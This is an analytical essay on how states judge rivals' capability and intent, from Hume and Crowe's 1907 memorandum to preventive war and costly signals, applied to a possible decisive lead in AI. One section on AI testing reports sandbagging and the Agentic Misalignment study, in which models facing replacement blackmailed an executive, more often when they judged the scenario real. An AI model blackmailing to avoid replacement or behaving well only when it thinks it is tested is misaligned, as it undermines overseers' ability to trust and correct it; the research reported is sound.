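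Athens lost the war in 404 BC, and Xenophon writes that the Athenians then feared they would suffer what they had done to the Melians. Thebes and Corinth wanted to destroy the city. Sparta refused, saying that Athens had served Greece well against the Persians, though Sparta may also have wanted a counterweight to Thebes. The Melians had been right that power could change hands, which gave Athens a selfish reason for decency. The same reason has applied to every empire so far, but a permanent lead in AI would remove it.

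In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people would be bound by humanity to treat them gently, but justice would not apply to them and they could have no property, so their only protection would be people's "compassion and kindness".

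Hume used "justice" to mean mainly the rules of property and promises. He thought people had developed these rules because everyone gains from them. Someone who can take whatever he wants from creatures that can't fight back gains nothing by respecting their property. Applied to states, his argument implies that a country with an overwhelming lead might still be kind to others but would have no obligation of justice to keep its treaties with them. Hume knew that people tended to imagine they had this much power when they did not. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over the peoples of the Americas had tempted them to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity.

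Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion. An infant can't resist or retaliate, yet most people think it has rights that don't depend on anybody's kindness. On a Kantian view, a person's claim to respect comes from being a rational agent, and Hume describes his creatures as rational. Hume may still have been right about how rules of justice arise and why people usually obey them. That matters more for predicting a dominant state's behaviour than whether the rules would still be valid. A government that believed in other countries' rights would have a reason to respect them, but those countries could not give it another.

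Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary defender of republican political theory, would object to one state's dominance even if that state behaved perfectly. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices, meaning without having to take that person's interests and opinions into account. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while the master stays in a good mood. He therefore has reason to flatter the master and avoid annoying him. By the same reasoning, a country that kept its independence only because a neighbour with superintelligent AI was kind would live under that neighbour's domination.

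Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master is almost certain never to interfere, they argue, the slave has lost little freedom, and the flattery matters because it shows that the master might interfere if it stopped. Someone who accepts this view could be satisfied by making the dominant state's leaders reliably good, while someone who agrees with Pettit would want other people to be able to stop those leaders, which means keeping some practical constraints however good the leaders are.

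### Dominant states that held back

Conscience can be stronger than these arguments may suggest. Most people who could safely rob a sleeping stranger don't seriously consider it, and they don't weigh the risks and gains again each time. Values that people learn in childhood, and that their laws and schools reinforce, can survive a great increase in power.

But if the advantage lasted, those values would have to hold for much longer than one leader's term. If each new leader independently had a 95% chance of never abusing it, the chance that ten in a row would never abuse it is about 60%, and for twenty it is about 36%. In practice, leaders of the same country are not independent, because the same institutions choose them, so a healthy system could do much better than this and a corrupt one much worse. A government could also build its present values into the AI that runs the state, which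 would protect good values from a bad successor but make bad values just as hard to remove.

States have sometimes used great power for moral ends at considerable expense. After 1815, Britain had by far the strongest navy in the world and used it to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. British merchants had been among the leaders of that trade until Parliament banned it in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, which cost nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. They attribute it largely to religious reformers whose votes governments needed in Parliament. Some ministers were probably sincere too, but on this account voters' morals were a practical constraint on them. Reformers might have had less influence over a government that did not need their votes.

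The United States kept a promise to a much weaker country in 1946. In 1934 Congress had passed a law giving the Philippines independence after a transition period. When that period ended, the United States was the strongest power in the world, and the Philippines lay in ruins and could not enforce the promise. The Americans left on schedule, though they kept military bases and demanded special rights for American businesses. Their motives had been mixed from the beginning, since American farmers wanted protection from Philippine sugar and trade unions wanted to keep out Filipino workers.

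## Judging risk from capability and from intent

American leaders kept their promise to the Philippines, but a foreign government would want to know more before it relied on the restraint of a much stronger state. It would want to estimate how likely that state was to do it serious harm. Defence analysts often approach the question with a short formula, threat = capability × intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to an article that the political scientist J. David Singer published in 1958. His version was

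threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer wanted to reduce the tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. By his formula, either side could stop seeming threatening by giving up its weapons or its hostile plans, and he proposed that both hand their weapons to the United Nations. As Greenhough notes, the hostile intent disappeared before the weapons did. Most of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons still existed after it collapsed.

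### What multiplication gets right and wrong

Multiplying capability by intent is better than adding them because a state needs both to do deliberate harm. France could destroy Britain's main cities with nuclear missiles, but Britain doesn't prepare for a French attack. If an analyst scored France 9 out of 10 for capability and 0 for intent, adding the scores would make France look fairly dangerous, while multiplying them would give the sensible answer of zero.

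But when analysts multiply capability by intent, the ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose they score two states from 1 to 10. State A gets 9 for capability and 2 for intent, for a product of 18. State B gets 4 for each, for a product of 16. On a scale from 0 to 9, every score would be one lower, and the products would be 8 for A and 9 for B. B would then rank as more dangerous than A, although the evidence about both states is the same.

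A more serious mistake is to estimate capability and intent separately, as if a state would want the same things however powerful it became. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a state tries to do harm and fails. Probabilities deal with all three problems:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(intent, given capability) × P(success, given both)

The first factor is the chance that the state acquires the means for a serious attempt. The second is the chance that it would make the attempt if it had those means, and the third is the chance that the attempt would work. The equation follows from the rules of probability if the harm requires all three. It covers only deliberate harm, so the risk of accidental war has to be added separately.

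Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), sorts states into three kinds, which help to show why the second factor matters so much. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power. Opportunistic states would like more power but don't pursue it when the consequences look severe. Status quo powers want only to keep their relative position. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that a government is expansionist, an 18% chance that it is opportunistic and an 80% chance that it is a status quo power. Today, with rivals able to hit back, only an expansionist government would attack, so the analyst puts the chance of hostile intent at 2%. If the government could attack without fear of the consequences, an opportunistic one would attack too, and the estimate would rise to 20%.

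Now suppose the government has a 30% chance of gaining that much power, and that any attack would then succeed. Using today's estimate of intent, the risk is 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6%. Using the estimate for a government that already has the power, it is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. The second figure is correct, and it is ten times the first even though the government's present intentions are the same in both calculations. An expert who says that a country "has no plans to attack" may be right about the present, but the risk depends on what the country would intend once it had the power.

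Governments that worry about the United States could reason in the same way. Patell and Guest list three things that such a government might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one if it is possible, and that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the government puts the first at 50% and the second at 60%, multiplying them gives the 30% in the example. Doubt about any of the three lowers its estimate of the risk, so a government can be deeply suspicious of American motives and still think the risk fairly small.

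If the third factor, the chance of success, is 90%, the 6% chance of an attack divides into a 5.4% chance of a successful attack and a 0.6% chance of a failed one. A failed attempt to disarm a nuclear power could kill more people than a successful one. Leaders' own estimate of their chance of success, whether or not it is accurate, also affects their intent, as in the earlier first-strike example.

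### What a state's restraint reveals

People often judge a state's intentions by what it has refrained from doing. How much they can learn from this depends on what a hostile state would have done in the same position. Let h be the suspicion that a state is hostile before anyone observes its conduct, and q the chance that a hostile state would have held back. If a peaceful state would certainly have held back, the suspicion afterwards should be

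hq / (hq + 1 − h)

The table starts from a suspicion of 20%.

| The state's position | Chance that a hostile state would have held back | Suspicion after seeing restraint |
|---|---|---|
| It could not have acted | 100% | 20% |
| It could have acted, but a hostile state would probably wait for a better moment | 95% | 19% |
| It could have acted, and a hostile state would have done so half the time | 50% | 11% |
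| It could have acted, and a hostile state would nearly always have done so | 10% | 2% |

Restraint by a state that could not have acted is no evidence of good intent. A weak country would leave its neighbours alone whether it was peaceful or waiting until it was stronger. Restraint is also very weak evidence if a hostile state would expect a better chance later. A country a year away from superintelligent AI has strong reason to avoid conflict for that year, whatever it plans to do afterwards.

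Often nobody knows whether the state could have acted. If there is an even chance that it could, and a hostile state would have used half of its real opportunities, then a hostile state would hold back 75% of the time, and seeing restraint lowers the probability that the state is hostile only to about 16%. American conduct between 1945 and 1949 is hard to judge for this reason, because historians disagree about how much the bomb would have let the United States do.

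One government's restraint is also limited evidence of how its successors will behave. If each government has an independent 5% chance of being hostile, as assumed earlier, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten successive governments will be. How long an advantage lasts therefore matters as much as how large it is. Assuming a 30% chance of gaining the advantage and certain success for any government that abuses it, the risk is 1.5% if the advantage lasts for one government and 12% if it lasts for ten.

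The 40% is somewhat too high because the same institutions choose all ten governments. Suppose a country's institutions are equally likely to be sound, giving each government a 1% chance of being hostile, or unsound, giving each a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one hostile government in ten falls to about 35%. Observers could also learn from experience, though slowly. Five restrained governments in a row would lower the estimated chance that the sixth is hostile from 5% to about 4%, and only if all five had been able to do the harm.

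### Crowe and Sanderson on Germany

British officials argued over a case of this kind in 1907. Germany already had the strongest army in Europe and had been building a battle fleet since 1898. On 1 January, Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office finished a long memorandum on German aims. Crowe (1907), in *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, wrote that the danger from a dominant neighbour had always been in direct proportion to its power and efficiency and to the "inevitableness" of its ambitions, a view close to the formula Singer proposed half a century later.

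Crowe reviewed two decades of quarrels over Africa, Samoa and China and found two explanations that fitted them. Germany might be deliberately aiming to dominate Europe and eventually the world. Or it might have no clear plan, and its bluster might come from confused leadership, a restless emperor and a habit of bullying that had been useful under Bismarck but no longer was. Germany's fleet seemed to support the first explanation. But a government with such a plan would surely have kept Britain friendly until the fleet was ready, and Germany had done the opposite.

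Crowe thought Britain did not have to decide whether Germany had a plan for dominance. A Germany without a plan might adopt one later as opportunities came up. Even if it never did, a Germany that drifted into dominance would be as great a menace as one that had plotted it. In modern terms, he refused to rely on an estimate of German intent in 1907, because what mattered was the intent of a future Germany with far more power. He recommended that Britain accept Germany's peaceful expansion and not try to stop its shipbuilding. But he also said Britain should lay down two ships for every German one, make no more one-sided concessions, and resist firmly as soon as Germany harmed British interests.

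Lord Sanderson, who had recently retired as the head civil servant at the Foreign Office, wrote a reply in February. He remembered many of the incidents differently. In his account, Bismarck had opposed colonies until public pressure forced him to support them, and Germany had often worked comfortably with Britain. He found Germany's touchiness unsurprising, because it had been a great power for only 35 years and had jealous neighbours on both sides. If acquiring territory was immoral, he thought, Germany's sins since 1871 were light compared with Britain's. He suggested that to a foreigner reading British newspapers, the empire must look like a giant sprawled over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream. He also expected German public opinion to restrain the government more and more.

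Crowe wrote in the margin that nobody could yet see any such tendency and that it would be imprudent to rely on one. His superiors agreed with him. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, called Crowe's memorandum most valuable and sent it to the Prime Minister, while Sanderson's went little further than Grey. Another minister, Lord Fitzmaurice, thought Crowe had paid too little attention to the Kaiser, who was "like a cat in a cupboard" and might jump out anywhere. He wrote that a change in this personal factor would transform the situation at once, which is a good reason to doubt any estimate of a country's intent that covers decades.

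The war of 1914 did not settle the argument in Crowe's favour. Historians with access to the German archives still disagree about whether Germany wanted domination or security, and some think British firmness made German leaders feel surrounded.

Crowe's advice not to choose between the explanations is sound for some decisions but not for others. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. It is worth taking if the risk is above 1%, so an official who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 20% can agree on it. Extra ships were perhaps such a precaution. If the only remedy is a preventive war that costs 10, the war is worth fighting at 20% but not at 2%, and the officials have to settle their disagreement about intent or act despite it.

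### Can states know one another's intentions?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can settle such disagreements. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He summarised his reasons the following year in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

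Only a handful of people in any government know its plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Observers therefore look for indirect signs, but Rosato argues that none is reliable. Even a state that wants only security may try to destroy its rivals to get it. Democratic leaders can often persuade the public to support a war, because they have more information than voters and more authority on security. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove that they are peaceful. Their weapons reveal little, because they need a mixture of types, and delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which types were offensive. Membership of international institutions is weak evidence when powerful members can break the rules without punishment. Past conduct is a good guide only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances, which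 is rare.

Deception makes intentions harder to judge. An aggressive state may act peacefully to catch its victims off guard, and a peaceful one may act tough to discourage attack. Even a government that somehow discovered a rival's present plans could not know what the rival would plan in ten years. Rosato concludes that if China continues to rise, intense competition with the United States is virtually inevitable. In a later book, Rosato examines pairs of great powers that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War, and finds that they mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage.

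*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) is a reply to Rosato in the same journal. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had both written books arguing that states can learn about each other from costly signals, meaning actions that a hostile state would be much less willing to take than a peaceful one. Any state can make a friendly speech, but an aggressor would be very reluctant to disband a large part of its army, because that would reduce its ability to attack. Glaser applies the same reasoning to arms build-ups. A state that builds more than it seems to need for defence gives others reason to think it wants to expand.

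Mikhail Gorbachev's policies are their best example. In 1987 he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States did. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men, and by February 1989 Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Suppose 80% of peaceful governments but only 20% of hostile ones would have done all this. An observer who had put the chance that the Soviet government was hostile at 20% would then lower it to about 6%. A sceptic could reply that the Soviet Union was running out of money, so a hostile government might have made the same cuts. If 60% of hostile governments would have acted this way, the observer's estimate would fall only to about 16%.

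Much of this dispute is about how much certainty a government needs. Rosato shows convincingly that great powers can't be confident of one another's good intentions. But they can still learn something about them, and a fall from 20% to 6% in the estimated chance that a rival is hostile could be enough to make an arms race or a preventive war not worth it. Rosato's argument that intentions may change in the future is harder to answer. Gorbachev's military cuts were good evidence of his own intentions, but he was out of power within three years. Patell and Guest make a similar point about AI. A state's conduct under today's pressures may reveal little about its conduct once those pressures have gone, which they call the "power shift" problem. Its aims may also change as leaders come and go or as power changes them, which they call the "type shift" problem.

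Stephen Walt's "balance of threat" theory supports the view that states at least act on their beliefs about intent. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt argued that states form alliances against whichever country threatens them most, which is not always the strongest. He judged threat by overall power, nearness, offensive military strength and aggressive intentions. During the Cold War the United States had a much larger economy than the Soviet Union, but most of western Europe allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, which was closer, had a large army suited to invasion and seemed more aggressive.

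Walt offered no formula for weighing the four factors, so different analysts could use his theory to reach different conclusions about the same state. He was also explaining what governments do, which leaves open whether they judge others correctly. Two of the factors, proximity and offensive capability, would be less useful for judging a state with superintelligent AI, because cyberattacks don't have to cross an ocean and other countries might not be able to tell offensive software from defensive. Those countries would then have to rely more on their estimate of intent, although it is the hardest of the four to make.

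### What leaders and intelligence services use

Yarhi-Milo studied how governments have made this estimate. She examined how Neville Chamberlain's government judged Nazi Germany, how Jimmy Carter's judged the Soviet Union as relations worsened in the late 1970s, and how Ronald Reagan's judged it as the Cold War ended. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

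She compared three accounts of how observers judge a rival's intent. If they judge it mainly by military strength, their opinions should change when the rival's forces grow or shrink. If they judge it by other actions a state would not take lightly, their opinions should change when the rival signs a binding treaty or invades a neighbour. Her own account, the "selective attention thesis", is that leaders and intelligence services rely on different evidence. Leaders rely on vivid information, especially their impressions of the people they meet, and on evidence that fits what they already believe. Intelligence services rely on counts of weapons and troops, because they have spent years learning to count them.

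The documents strongly supported selective attention and only partly supported the other two accounts. *Summary and Implications*, the last chapter of her later book, reports that selective attention also did better than a fourth account, in which observers infer intent from a rival's military doctrine. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016, *Q&A*), she said that leaders' intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports.

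The Carter case shows why costly signals may not settle an argument about intent. In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting its long-range nuclear forces, and in December it invaded Afghanistan. Both were costly signals, but they pointed in opposite directions. An official who already distrusted Moscow could dismiss the treaty as a trick and see the invasion as proof of hostile intent, while one who trusted it more could take the treaty seriously and blame the invasion on local trouble.

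Yarhi-Milo deliberately doesn't judge whether the leaders she studies were right, but vivid impressions can be badly wrong. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word. Hitler broke his promises about Czechoslovakia within six months. All three of her cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, because other governments' records were too thin. Officials in Beijing may judge other states' intentions quite differently.

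Neither habit produces an estimate of what a rival would do with much more power. A leader's impression covers one person under present conditions, and a count of missiles measures capability. With AI, intelligence services may lose even that measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as aircraft or missiles, and that existing assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Services that can no longer count a rival's strength might give more weight to its intentions, or might count something less useful, such as data centres.

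### Two opposite errors

Observers sometimes infer intent from capability alone. In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, warned his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered them to look for signs of a surprise attack. Officers in London had to report how many lights were on in government buildings at night and the price of donated blood, though British blood donors were not paid. Soviet leaders were reacting partly to Reagan's speeches and partly to their memory of the German invasion in 1941. They also knew that the United States was about to put missiles in West Germany that they believed could reach Moscow in less than ten minutes. Because an attack would have been easier than before, they concluded too quickly that Washington wanted one. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of an American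 first strike.

The opposite error is to infer that a state can't act because it hasn't. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt declared that 1971 would be the year of decision in his conflict with Israel, and then did nothing. In the spring of 1973 Egypt mobilised its army, and Israel called up troops at considerable expense, but no attack came. By October, Egyptian troops had gathered again along the Suez Canal. Israeli military intelligence believed Egypt wouldn't fight until it had aircraft able to strike Israel's air bases, but the Egyptian army crossed the canal on 6 October.

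Israeli analysts were right that Egypt could not reconquer the whole of Sinai, but they had judged its capability against the wrong aim. Sadat wanted only a foothold on the far bank of the Suez Canal, to force negotiations, and he needed little more than bridges, infantry and anti-aircraft missiles to get it. Each month that passed without an attack made the analysts' mistaken assessment seem better supported.

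Both errors are easy to make in arguments about AI. Someone who fears a country may assume that it will use any advantage it gets, and someone who thinks AI is overrated may point out that no state has yet used it to coerce a great power. Capability does make some intentions worth worrying about, and failure to act is some evidence of incapacity. But it is a mistake to infer intent from capability, or incapacity from inaction, without considering other explanations.

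Comparisons of American and Chinese intentions often run into this problem. In February 2026 Robert Wright asked in his newsletter, Nonzero, which of the two countries would do more damage if a new technology let it dominate the planet. He noted that China had not launched a military assault on a sovereign country since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He also listed American attacks since then on Grenada, Panama, Serbia, Iraq, Iran and Venezuela that in his view broke the United Nations Charter.

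The record is fair evidence that American governments use force when they expect to lose little by it. It is weaker evidence that Chinese governments don't, because for most of those years China had few ships, aircraft or bases for fighting far from home. Its restraint belongs partly in the first row of the table, with states that could not have acted. Wright claims only that American dominance should worry people too, not that China would be safe with such power.

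China's more recent conduct is therefore more informative than its conduct in the 1980s. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, criticise an article that finds continuity in China's goals. They argue that even if those goals have stayed the same, China has become more active and more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, citing its clashes with neighbours. If they are right, an estimate of Chinese intent made twenty years ago would be too low today, even if China's goals have not changed.

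### How power can change intent

Temptation explains much of this. An opportunistic government attacks when it expects its losses to be small enough, so more power makes it more dangerous even if its wishes stay the same. Its leaders' wishes may also change, since someone who has never been able to get his way by force may not have thought seriously about whether he would like to. Patell and Guest mention the old idea that absolute power corrupts, and add that a decisive advantage would be so far outside any official's experience that rivals may assume the worst.

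Power also affects who seeks office. Suppose 5% of the people who might run for president would abuse a decisive advantage, and that once the office controls superintelligent AI, these people are three times as likely to run as everyone else. If every candidate is equally likely to win, the probability that the winner would abuse the advantage is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.95), or about 14%, even though power has corrupted no one. Voters who recognise dangerous candidates could lower this probability, but such candidates would try to hide their intentions.

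A similar effect applies to states. If aggressive governments try harder than peaceful ones to build superintelligent AI, then a government that has built it is more likely to be aggressive. This inference is much weaker if peaceful governments are also racing because they fear being second.

Fear can create hostility where there was none. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis analysed how one state's efforts to make itself safer can make others less safe. The other states arm in response, which the first state sees as a reason to arm further. A state with a growing lead in AI might want nothing from its rivals, but if they sabotaged its data centres out of fear, it would then have a reason to attack them.

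Crowe had seen the same danger in Britain's position. He wrote that a country supreme at sea was in effect the neighbour of every country with a coast, so it would naturally inspire jealousy and fear, and might face a coalition of the whole world. He thought Britain had avoided this by protecting other countries' independence and keeping its markets open to their trade. The argument is flattering to Britain, but it gives a dominant state a practical reason to care how its intentions look.

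A decisive advantage could reduce a state's hostile intent if most of that intent comes from insecurity. Many wars have begun at least partly from fear, and a government that no longer feared anybody would have no need to start a war in self-defence. Much would depend on whether its leaders felt secure while rivals could still catch up, because if they did not, they could be tempted to end the competition by force.

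Saperstein (1994) noted in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent" on the stability* that older models followed the growth of weapons while newer ones followed the relationship between countries, and that common sense suggests each should affect the other. In a simple model that combines the two, each state's hostility rises with its rival's arms, and its spending on arms rises with its own hostility. A small scare dies away if both responses are weak, but grows until something stops it if they are strong enough. Such a model can show how a spiral works, but nobody has reliable figures for how strongly the United States or China would respond to the other's lead in AI.

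### The same distinction in AI testing

People who test AI systems also separate what a system can do from what it would do. They usually speak of its propensities rather than its intentions, because a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way and doesn't imply that the system has a mind. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, introduced much of the current framework. It proposed that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or manipulation, and separately whether it tends to use its capabilities to cause harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk.

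Shevlane and colleagues recommended treating a system as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful tendencies. This resembles Crowe's advice on Germany and has the same merits and drawbacks. It is sensible when the precaution is tighter security or more testing, but less helpful when the only precaution is to give up a useful system, because then the likelihood of harm matters a great deal. Companies' own safety rules have mostly set their thresholds by capability too.

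Like governments, people who test AI models can confuse capability with intent. A model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it, so a refusal does not show incapacity. Developers therefore often test a version of the model trained not to refuse. A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Conversely, a high score on a hacking test does not show that a model would hack anyone without being asked.

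Propensity is harder to measure, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers led by Aengus Lynch at Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of email at an imaginary firm. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Several models often tried to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. When it concluded that the situation was real, it attempted blackmail in about 55% of runs, compared with about 7% when it concluded that it was being tested. The story was contrived to leave the model few other options, and these figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference. But they suggest that good behaviour in an obvious test is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, much as a weak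 state's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

People testing an AI model have advantages that no intelligence service has when judging a foreign government. They can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of its situation, and look for signs of deception in its internal calculations. If a model does no harm in 1,000 independent trials, they can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harm is below about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. But a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 harmful acts in a million uses, and the 0.3% limit applies only to situations like those in the trials.

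The power shift problem applies here too. A tester can simulate a chance for the model to take over a country's armed forces, but the model may recognize that it is a simulation. A test that gave it a real chance would be too dangerous to run.

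## Whether a dominant state could make its restraint believable

A foreign government can't test a rival's behaviour in thousands of trials, as developers can with an AI model. It has to decide whether to interfere before it sees what the rival does with a decisive advantage, because by then it could no longer resist. A state that wanted nothing from its neighbours might therefore provoke an attack just by getting stronger, and the danger of that attack would be a practical constraint on it. To escape this constraint, it would need to make a credible commitment, a promise that others have good reason to believe.

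### Why a rival might attack first

Robert Powell analysed the general problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), and Patell and Guest adapt his reasoning to AI. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. But a state that is about to become much stronger can't easily bind itself to terms it accepted while weaker.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. Today each would have an even chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10, so each expects 40 from fighting. Sharing the territory equally would give each 50. But next year one state will have AI that makes it almost certain to win, and it could then take the remaining 90 without a fight. The most it can give its rival before then is this year's 10. If the rival expects to lose everything after that, it will prefer to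 fight now for an expected 40.

Neither side has misunderstood the other in this example. Suppose the leader might be peaceful and go on sharing equally, which would give the rival 45 of the remaining 90. Even if the leader also hands over this year's 10, the rival does better by waiting only if it thinks the leader is at least two-thirds likely to be peaceful. A rival that put the chance at 60% would still attack, even though it thought the leader was probably peaceful.

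If war were more destructive, so that the rival lost 45 by fighting instead of 10, it would expect only 5 from war and would wait even if it completely distrusted the leader. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States after Hiroshima, although it faced a hostile country with a revolutionary weapon. Stalin could threaten western Europe with his army while he built his own atomic bomb. A government that expects to catch up, or can protect itself in another way in the meantime, has much less reason to start a preventive war.

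### How likely is a war over AI?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. People who want the United States to race assume that the first country to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If these assumptions are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and could attack before it was finished. They might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, gambling that the United States would not answer a limited attack with all-out nuclear war.

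A state could race without much risk of war if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman reply that supporters of a race already assume that governments are well informed, that a project of the necessary size would be nearly impossible to hide, and that the United States might lose a close race. Their argument is a good answer to someone who accepts the premises, but it doesn't show that war is likely, because they assume the decisive advantage without arguing for it.

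Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen, and reasons to fear that it might. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. Citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But either country might take the risk if it could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would make any crisis there more dangerous. The point about science fiction is weaker now that American officials ordinarily call AI "super intelligence".

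In 2025, Burdette and other RAND researchers published *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*. Patell and Guest place that article at the low end of published opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end. No state has yet fought a war to stop another's AI programme, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The disagreement is partly about whether a decisive advantage is possible, and partly about whether a frightened government would recognise it in time and think an attack would work.

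### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their scheme "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would try. To keep any clash limited, they recommend that governments build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

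This scheme is meant to prevent any state from becoming dominant, so that nobody has to trust a dominant one. In a later article, which Patell and Guest quote, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately.

Sabotage would also be harder to use as a deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A government would know if a nuclear weapon destroyed one of its cities, but it might not know when a rival's research had become a bid for dominance, because a company can use its best systems internally for months before releasing them. If the government waited until it was certain, it might act too late, but attacking on suspicion might start a war over an ordinary commercial product. The attack might also only delay the rival, since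 a developer can keep copies of a trained model in several places. In their 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that this kind of deterrence would succeed, and Rendall and colleagues also think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

Deterrence by sabotage still needs a believable promise. Patell and Guest recall Schelling's point that a threat deters only if it comes with an assurance. A state that expected its rivals to sabotage its data centres whatever it did would have no reason to give up its bid for dominance. The rivals would have to convince it that they would leave its ordinary AI industry alone, and they might be tempted to break that promise for commercial advantage.

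### Four ways to pay for a promise

Patell and Guest consider the harder case, in which one state gains a decisive advantage. They ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made such "trampling" easy. Other researchers had published shorter pieces on restraint and related ideas a few weeks earlier. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen wrote *AI and Grand Strategy: The Case for Restraint* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). At RAND, Michael Mazarr wrote about promoting stability on the path to superintelligence, and David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argued that America needs a "rideout" strategy during the transition to AGI. Restraint therefore has some support at institutes that advise the American government.

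Patell and Guest propose restraint because it would benefit the United States, not as a favour to China or Russia. An American government that has no wish to trample other countries gives up little by promising not to, and the promise could avert a terrible war. It would have to cover American companies as well as the government, because foreigners may see little difference between them. For example, Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power.

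A state's promise of restraint has to hold through both a change in its power (the power shift) and a change in its aims (the type shift). Either change makes its present conduct a poor guide to its later conduct. A power shift also weakens penalties, because a sum that is large for a state today may be small once the state is far more powerful. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3% of American output now, but would be about 0.4% if output grew eightfold.

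Diplomats and scholars usually look for costly signals. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these signals by when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later conduct.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Whether its conduct matters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The immediate expense of mobilising troops |
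| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge |
| Reducible cost | Now | It gets the payment back if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party |

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to attack before the leading state gains a decisive advantage. The rival doesn't know whether the leader's government is restrained or aggressive. Avoiding a war is worth 50 to either type. Exploiting dominance is worth a further 100 to the aggressive type and nothing to the restrained one.

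The restrained government would pay up to 50 in advance to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 150, because the payment would also buy it a chance to exploit its advantage later. If the rival asks for 40, both types will pay. If it asks for 100, only the aggressive type will, so the payment should alarm the rival rather than reassure it. The rival cannot set a price that only the restrained government would pay. Spreading the payment over several years makes no difference, because the state owes the instalments however it behaves.

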